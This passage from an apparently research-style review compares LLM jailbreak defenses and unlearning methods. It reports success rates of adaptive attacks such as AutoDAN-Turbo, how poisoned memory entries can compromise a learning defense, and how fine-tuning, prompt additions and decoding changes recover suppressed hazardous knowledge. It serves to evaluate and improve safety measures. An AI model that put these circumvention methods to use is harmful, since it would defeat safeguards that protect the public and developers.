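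Shen and colleagues also found that the choice of judge greatly affected the results. A rule that checks for refusals gave much higher attack success rates than three language models used as judges. Its agreement with them was only 0.07 to 0.13, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A defense that makes a model give evasive answers could score poorly under this rule and well with the other judges.

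### What happens when the attacker learns and the defense does not?

Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that learn in *Self-Evolving Defense*. They tested their own defense and two existing ones on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a recent open model. The existing defenses were Llama Guard 3, a classifier that flags harmful content, and SafeHarbor, which looks up safety rules that fit the request. All the questions came from HarmBench. Two of the attacks, AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, revise their prompts after seeing the defended model's responses, with a limited number of queries per question.

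| Attack | No defense | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts prepared in advance | 25.6% | 8.2% | 9.6% | 3.1% |
| X-Teaming | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% | 17.8% |

Llama Guard stopped about two-thirds of the prepared attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it made almost no difference to AutoDAN-Turbo, even though the attackers in these tests saw only the model's responses and had limited attempts. Nasr and colleagues recommend attackers with much more knowledge and effort available.

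Choosing a model that was harder to jailbreak gave more protection than adding either fixed defense to a vulnerable one. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 30.3% of the time on undefended GLM-5.2 and 19.4% on undefended Kimi K3, two other recent open models. Both rates are far below its rate on DeepSeek with Llama Guard or SafeHarbor. On Kimi K3, the two defenses lowered the rate only to 16.6% and 12.2%.

The study didn't include goal prioritization or Safe Unlearning, but neither changes after deployment. Self-Evolving Defense updates itself by having another copy of the model judge each completed exchange. If the answer was harmful, the system writes a rule against that kind of failure and adds relevant rules to later prompts. It resembles the prompt version of goal prioritization, except that its instructions change in response to earlier failures.

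Le and colleagues report impressive results, but they designed both the defense and the comparison. The attacks they tested were also general ones, and none was designed to exploit the stored rules. They note that attackers have compromised other systems of this type by planting bad entries in memory, so a defense that learns may also give attackers a new target.

Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage to updating a defense during training. They compared JPU, which searches for new weaknesses as the model changes, with a version that used a fixed set of attack prompts. JPU had a lower attack success rate on three attack methods, and giving the fixed version more varied prompts didn't eliminate the difference. Safe Unlearning might also benefit if developers looked for harmful answers that the trained model still gives and added them to the forget set.

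### Can a breakable defense still be useful?

A defense that a determined attacker can break may still stop many people. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need an average of 1.5 attempts against ChatGPT without a defense, where the ASR is 66.4%. The average would rise to 28 attempts with the defense, at an ASR of 3.6%, or 13 at the 7.8% measured in the adaptive test. Someone typing into a chat window might give up before succeeding, and the company running the service might notice the failed attempts and close the account.

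An attacker with a program can make 28 attempts with almost no effort. Nasr and colleagues write that a standard gradient attack uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to find one short text. But their study doesn't refute the claim that a defense makes attacks harder, because they tested whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Such an increase in difficulty can be large. The UK AI Security Institute reported a fortyfold increase in expert effort between two models. The Tsinghua papers report no comparable measurement. Reporting the number of queries or hours until the first success would show whether either method increases the required effort enough to matter.

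The other common reply is that a defense can be one layer among several. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. An adaptive attacker undermines this calculation by searching for an input that passes both at once. Nasr and colleagues got past several filters combined, but they still consider filters useful as part of a broader defense because filters are easy to add and stop less skilled attackers.

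Goal prioritization and Safe Unlearning may be worth combining because they fail on different attacks. In the AISafetyLab results, Safe Unlearning did much better against AutoDAN, while goal prioritization did much better against DeepInception and Jailbroken. If a model with both defenses did as well on each attack as the better of the two, the average ASR would be 5.6%, compared with 10.2% for goal prioritization and 14.8% for Safe Unlearning. The benchmark tested the methods only separately, so it doesn't show whether the combination would do this well. A model with both defenses might also refuse more harmless questions than a model with either one.

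Layering makes most sense for a hosted service, where the developer controls the prompt, can run filters and can see repeated attempts. Someone who downloads a model can delete the goal prioritization prompt and switch off any filter. Safe Unlearning changes the model's weights, so it could still offer some protection, unless the user can undo it with further training.

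## Is the harmful knowledge gone, or can it be relearned?

Most of the knowledge is probably still in the model. Researchers have repeatedly restored supposedly unlearned knowledge with a little further training. Nobody seems to have published such a test of Safe Unlearning, but the most similar methods did badly. The problem is most serious for open models, whose users can train them however they like.

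### Removal and suppression

Unlearning can make an answer improbable by removal, which takes the knowledge out of the weights, or by suppression, which leaves it there but stops the model from normally expressing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal exactly. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should contain no clue about which year is correct. Let *Y* be the correct answer, θ the original weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete if

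$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge.

Further training should have different results depending on whether the harmful knowledge was removed or only suppressed. If it was removed, the model has to learn each fact again from data that contains it, about as slowly as a model that never knew it. If it was suppressed, training only has to undo the suppression. A few examples may be enough, even if they contain none of the missing facts, and training on some of those facts should also bring back the others.

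### Why high perplexity doesn't show removal

Zhang and colleagues treat the perplexity of harmful answers as a measure of how thoroughly a model has unlearned harmful knowledge. But perplexity depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to those answers, and suppressing the knowledge can lower these probabilities as much as removing it can.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's outputs can reveal little about whether it still has the knowledge it was trained to forget. They trained a small model on English and Korean text, with Korean as the knowledge to remove, and an "oracle" model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. The bilingual model now appeared to have forgotten Korean by any test of its outputs,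 including perplexity.

When the researchers trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same oracle, was about as slow as the oracle, so the advantage must have come from something left in the formerly bilingual model's old weights. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result.

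So even a model with the right perplexity on every text could still have the knowledge. Zhang and colleagues measured perplexity only on sample answers, which is even weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 13 unlearning methods, similarly criticizes methods that change the weights for relying on the assumption that a model's answers to test questions are enough to show what it still knows.

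### What the ripple effect suggests

The ripple effect is a reason to doubt that unlearning removes harmful knowledge. If the forget set contains nothing about bombs, the training examples provide no way to locate the weights that store facts about explosives. This fits the earlier explanation that unlearning weakens a general way of responding and leaves most of the facts in place.

In *SoSBench* (2025), a safety benchmark covering six scientific domains, researchers used RMU to make a model unlearn biology and chemistry. The model became slightly safer, mainly because it got worse at biology, and the benefit did not transfer. But when Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1 with RMU on harmful answers, hand-written jailbreaks with new questions succeeded on 0.5% of attempts, compared with 67.8% without a defense.

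The same method thus had a much wider effect when it targeted harmful answers than when it targeted scientific knowledge. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and tests, but it fits the view that the effects that spread are mostly changes in behavior.

### Early recovery studies

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested a single model, "Who's Harry Potter", in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. Eldan and Russinovich made the model in 2023 by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on text that replaced details of the Harry Potter books with generic ones. They measured success by "familiarity", a GPT-4 rating of how well the model could continue passages about the books. Familiarity was 77% lower than for the original model.

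Some of this forgetting was robust. When Lynch and colleagues translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian, the model was still less familiar with the books than the original model was, and jailbreaks raised its familiarity only modestly. But it answered trivia questions about as well as the original, and slightly better when it had to write short answers. The researchers could also read the answers to easy questions from its internal states as accurately as from the original's. The unlearning had evidently changed how the model wrote about Harry Potter more than what it knew.

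Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the full text, brought the model's familiarity with them close to its original level. This is weak evidence that the knowledge had only been suppressed, because that much text could have taught it to the model again. A better test would use training data that doesn't contain the answers.

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, did this with hazardous biology. They compared three versions of the open model Zephyr-7B: one trained with RMU, one with NPO plus a loss on a retain set, and one with DPO as an example of ordinary safety training. The table shows accuracy on 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark, where guessing would score about 25%. The original model scored 64.4%.

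| Attempt at recovery | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Training on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Training on 10 examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Changing internal states while the model runs | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Adding text to the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |

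The retain set covered general biology and did not overlap with the hazardous material. Even so, training on ten examples from it recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy lost with NPO and more than nine-tenths with RMU. With 1,000 examples, all three models recovered completely. The last three rows are also strong evidence that the knowledge was suppressed, because none of those changes trains the model on any biology.

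NPO resisted recovery better than RMU and DPO in every test in the table, and Łucki and colleagues saw "signs of deep unlearning" in it. But NPO also reduced the model's general knowledge, lowering its MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%. This general loss may explain some of the accuracy that the tests didn't recover, but it can't easily explain NPO's advantage over DPO, which lowered the score to 49.7% and still allowed more recovery.

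Recovered accuracy on a multiple-choice test shows that the information is present, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can turn it into good instructions for an attacker. Text added to the prompt could make the RMU model converse normally again, but many of its answers were wrong and overconfident.

*Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) also found that retraining on harmless data undid unlearning. It tested RMU and LLMU. Yao and colleagues introduced LLMU in 2023, and its three losses closely resemble those of Safe Unlearning.

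### Recovering facts that nobody retrained

Retraining a model on the facts it was made to forget leaves it unclear whether the model remembered them or learned them again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from each other. They made a model unlearn all of these facts, then retrained it on most of them and tested it on the rest.

Suppose a model unlearns the years of many twentieth-century events. Someone then retrains it on four-fifths of the dates and asks about the rest. One event's date doesn't reveal the date of an unrelated event. So if the model can now date the events left out of retraining, those dates must have been stored in it all along, and retraining has undone a general tendency not to give dates.

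Deeb and Roger used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and did this with event dates, general knowledge from MMLU and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In each case, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. They express the result as

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

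The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. The methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a loss on a retain set, and training on random wrong answers. Stronger unlearning with RMU didn't prevent recovery of the event dates, even when it reduced accuracy on other material to 25%.

Guessing alone scores about 25% on questions with four options, so a model that had lost all the knowledge would still have a recovery rate of about a third if the original model answered about three-quarters of them correctly. Rates of 88% or more are far above that.

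The result was different for birthdays of invented people, which the model had recently learned through fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, close to what guessing would produce if the original model knew nearly all the dates. The rate was still high for RMU. Knowledge from fine-tuning may be shallower and easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

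NPO's success on TOFU, the test its developers used, may not carry over to knowledge of real crimes and weapons. Models learn that knowledge in pretraining, but they learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning.

Deeb and Roger also checked whether their test could detect knowledge they knew was still there. They taught a model a set of birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned dates fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%.

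A low recovery rate would not prove that the knowledge was removed, though. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also works only for separate facts, not for skills such as programming, where practice on one problem helps with the next.

### What newer studies have found

These studies used models from 2023 and 2024, but later work has reached much the same conclusion. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods for open models. A July 2026 survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, still calls the work of Łucki and colleagues the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation of unlearning and repeats their conclusion that unlearning mainly obscures knowledge, as safety fine-tuning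 does.

Unlearning methods differ in which kind of retraining they resist. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compares methods that directly lower the probability of unwanted text, such as NPO, with methods that disturb the model's internal states, such as RMU. The NPO group generally resisted retraining on the forgotten subject better, while the RMU group better resisted fine-tuning on unrelated material. NPO might therefore suit a developer who worries about deliberate relearning, and RMU one who expects customers to fine-tune the model for other purposes.

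*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) scores an unlearning method by the highest accuracy that any of several jailbreaks can recover, so a method that resists most of them still scores poorly if one succeeds. It tests RMU, NPO, SimNPO and two other methods, but not Safe Unlearning.

### What would happen to Safe Unlearning?

None of the relearning studies above tested Safe Unlearning. The best available guide to how it would fare is NPO, whose loss Safe Unlearning uses for unlearning. The version of NPO that Łucki and colleagues tested also had a loss on harmless examples, so Safe Unlearning mainly adds a refusal loss.

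Adding refusal training is unlikely to make recovery much harder, because it teaches a behavior without removing facts. The DPO model, which had also learned to refuse, recovered more than the NPO model did. LLMU combined unlearning with training on alternative answers, and harmless data was enough to undo it.

Zhang and colleagues' forget set is also less suited to removing facts. It contains answers to 100 questions about many kinds of harm, so most dangerous facts never appeared in training. Łucki and colleagues instead trained their NPO model on questions and answers drawn from scientific documents about the hazardous subject. A model trained on Zhang and colleagues' set probably keeps more of its knowledge of any one subject than the NPO model did.

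The very high perplexities after Safe Unlearning may be a reason to expect more resistance to relearning, since retraining would have to raise some probabilities by a factor of thousands or more. But suppressing knowledge without removing it can also produce extreme probabilities, and a small change to whatever causes the suppression might reverse many of them at once.

The ripple effect might also work in reverse, so that retraining an unlearned model on a few harmful answers about theft makes it answer questions about bombs too. Researchers could check this by retraining the model on some harmful topics and testing it on others, as Deeb and Roger did with facts.

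Researchers would need to check whether the answers are correct, because a classifier for harmful text might also flag answers that are confident but wrong. If the model became willing to answer but got the facts wrong, this would suggest that unlearning had removed some knowledge. Accurate answers on topics absent from the retraining data would show that the knowledge had remained in the model after unlearning.

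### Who can retrain a model?

Defenders of unlearning can reply that relearning isn't a jailbreak, because it requires the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Someone with only chat access can't retrain the model, so suppressing the knowledge well may stop them as effectively as removing it. Deeb and Roger accept that safety doesn't strictly require removal, but they recommend aiming for it because resistance to jailbreaks is hard to measure and researchers tend to overestimate it.

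Hosted models are still exposed in some ways. Łucki and colleagues recovered part of the lost accuracy by adding text to the prompt, although they needed the weights to find that text. If ten examples of general biology can restore hazardous knowledge, a customer who fine-tunes a hosted model for ordinary biology work could also weaken the protection by accident. The company hosting the model can test the customized version before making it available, or restrict fine-tuning.

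Users can train their copies of an open model in private, and the developer can't recall those copies. Safe Unlearning should therefore not be the main reason to believe that an open model is safe to release.

### Do newer methods remove more?

Several later methods aim to remove harmful knowledge more completely. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, argue that earlier defenses failed because they had not fully deleted it. Their method, CKU, which they presented at ACL in July 2025, first tries to find the weights that store useful knowledge. It scores each weight by

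$$\text{importance} = \left| w \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} \right|$$

where $w$ is the weight and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on ordinary questions and answers. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. CKU locks the highest-scoring 80% of neurons in the layers it trains, then applies gradient ascent on harmful answers to the rest, stopping once the loss reaches a set level.

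Shi and colleagues tested CKU with four kinds of attack, none of which retrained the model. The most revealing one changes only how the model picks its next token. Without a system prompt, this attack succeeded 92% of the time on the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, 73% after Safe Unlearning and 71% after CKU. With a system prompt, the rates were 19%, 8% and 7%.

These figures may overstate the harm because the researchers counted any answer without a typical refusal phrase as a success. But rates above 70% are hard to explain if the harmful knowledge was deleted. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful content may persist in the part of the model they protect. This is likely a weakness of the design, because the same neurons can store both useful and harmful information.

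Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeLLM*, make a stronger claim and call their method's forgetting "irreversible". SafeLLM detects a harmful answer, identifies the token that contributes most to the harm, and traces it to the layers that do most to produce it. It then calculates a change to the weights of each chosen layer:

$$\Delta = E K^{\top}\left(K K^{\top} + \lambda K_c K_c^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

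Here *K* contains the layer's internal states for the harmful token, *E* is the desired change in the layer's output, $K_c$ contains states for harmless text, and λ sets how strongly to preserve the output for that text. The resulting edit is small. It changes the output for the harmful states and leaves the rest nearly unchanged.

This formula does not prevent further training from changing the same weights again. The evidence for irreversibility consists of jailbreak tests and perplexity measurements, with no attempt at retraining. Li, Wu and colleagues use the term to mean that similar adversarial prompts do not bring the harmful answers back. Such resistance to prompts is a much weaker property than the word suggests, and it is incomplete. On Vicuna-7B, jailbreaks of questions from StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, still succeeded 6.2% of the time after training, compared with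 79.7% before.

SafeLLM also did no better than Safe Unlearning in some of these tests. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same kind of jailbreaks succeeded 7.9% of the time after SafeLLM and 6.9% after Safe Unlearning. The paper's examples also suggest that the knowledge was suppressed. In one, a model had become very unlikely to mention a drug in a harmful answer but could still explain what the drug was and how it worked. This helps users with harmless questions, but it means the information was still in the model.

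*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) more directly addresses the difference between removing knowledge and suppressing it. Its method filters each training update twice, once to protect general abilities and once to block "spurious suppressors", changes that would hide harmful knowledge without erasing it. The paper describes the resulting models as robust to retraining. That is the right goal, and retraining on some facts and testing on others, as Deeb and Roger did, would be a good way to check whether the method achieves it.

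### Keeping the knowledge out

Another option is to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out documents related to biological threats. Their filter searches each document for terms from a list, then either drops every document with at least two of those terms or passes them to a classifier that judges the content. The stricter version, which uses only the list, removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

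The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of the best defenses added after training. Those defenses included circuit breakers, which rivaled Safe Unlearning against jailbreaks. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

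A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool. Circuit breakers helped prevent this, so the two defenses complement each other. But no defense in the study, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information.

Filtering also works better for some harms than others. Specialized knowledge about viruses appears in a limited set of documents that a filter can identify. Advice about theft draws on common knowledge, and a model can write a racist insult without any specialized knowledge. Filtering is therefore a good way to withhold technical knowledge, but it can't replace training a model to refuse. It also doesn't help with a model that has already been trained, unless the developer retrains it.

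Distillation starts from an existing model, the "teacher", and trains a new "student" model to copy its outputs. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method to the teacher, then trained a student with random initial weights to copy it. The student learned the abilities the teacher still expressed, but not those that unlearning had suppressed. In the Korean and arithmetic experiments, students relearned the forgotten material much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

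Training a new model this way is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here *N* is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old model to discard. More damage makes the model harder to retrain but takes more computing power to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computing power.

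UNDO did less well on a more realistic task. With Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and the WMDP questions, it slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by almost 5% on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model with too little data, only 0.015% of the amount in its original training set.

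Distillation might not remove harmful knowledge as well after Safe Unlearning. The student fails to learn suppressed knowledge only if the teacher withholds it throughout the distillation data. A model trained with Safe Unlearning withholds harmful answers but still explains related facts in response to harmless questions, so it could pass those facts on to the student. To remove them, a developer would first need an unlearning method that also suppresses them in harmless contexts, and users with legitimate questions about the subject would lose those answers.
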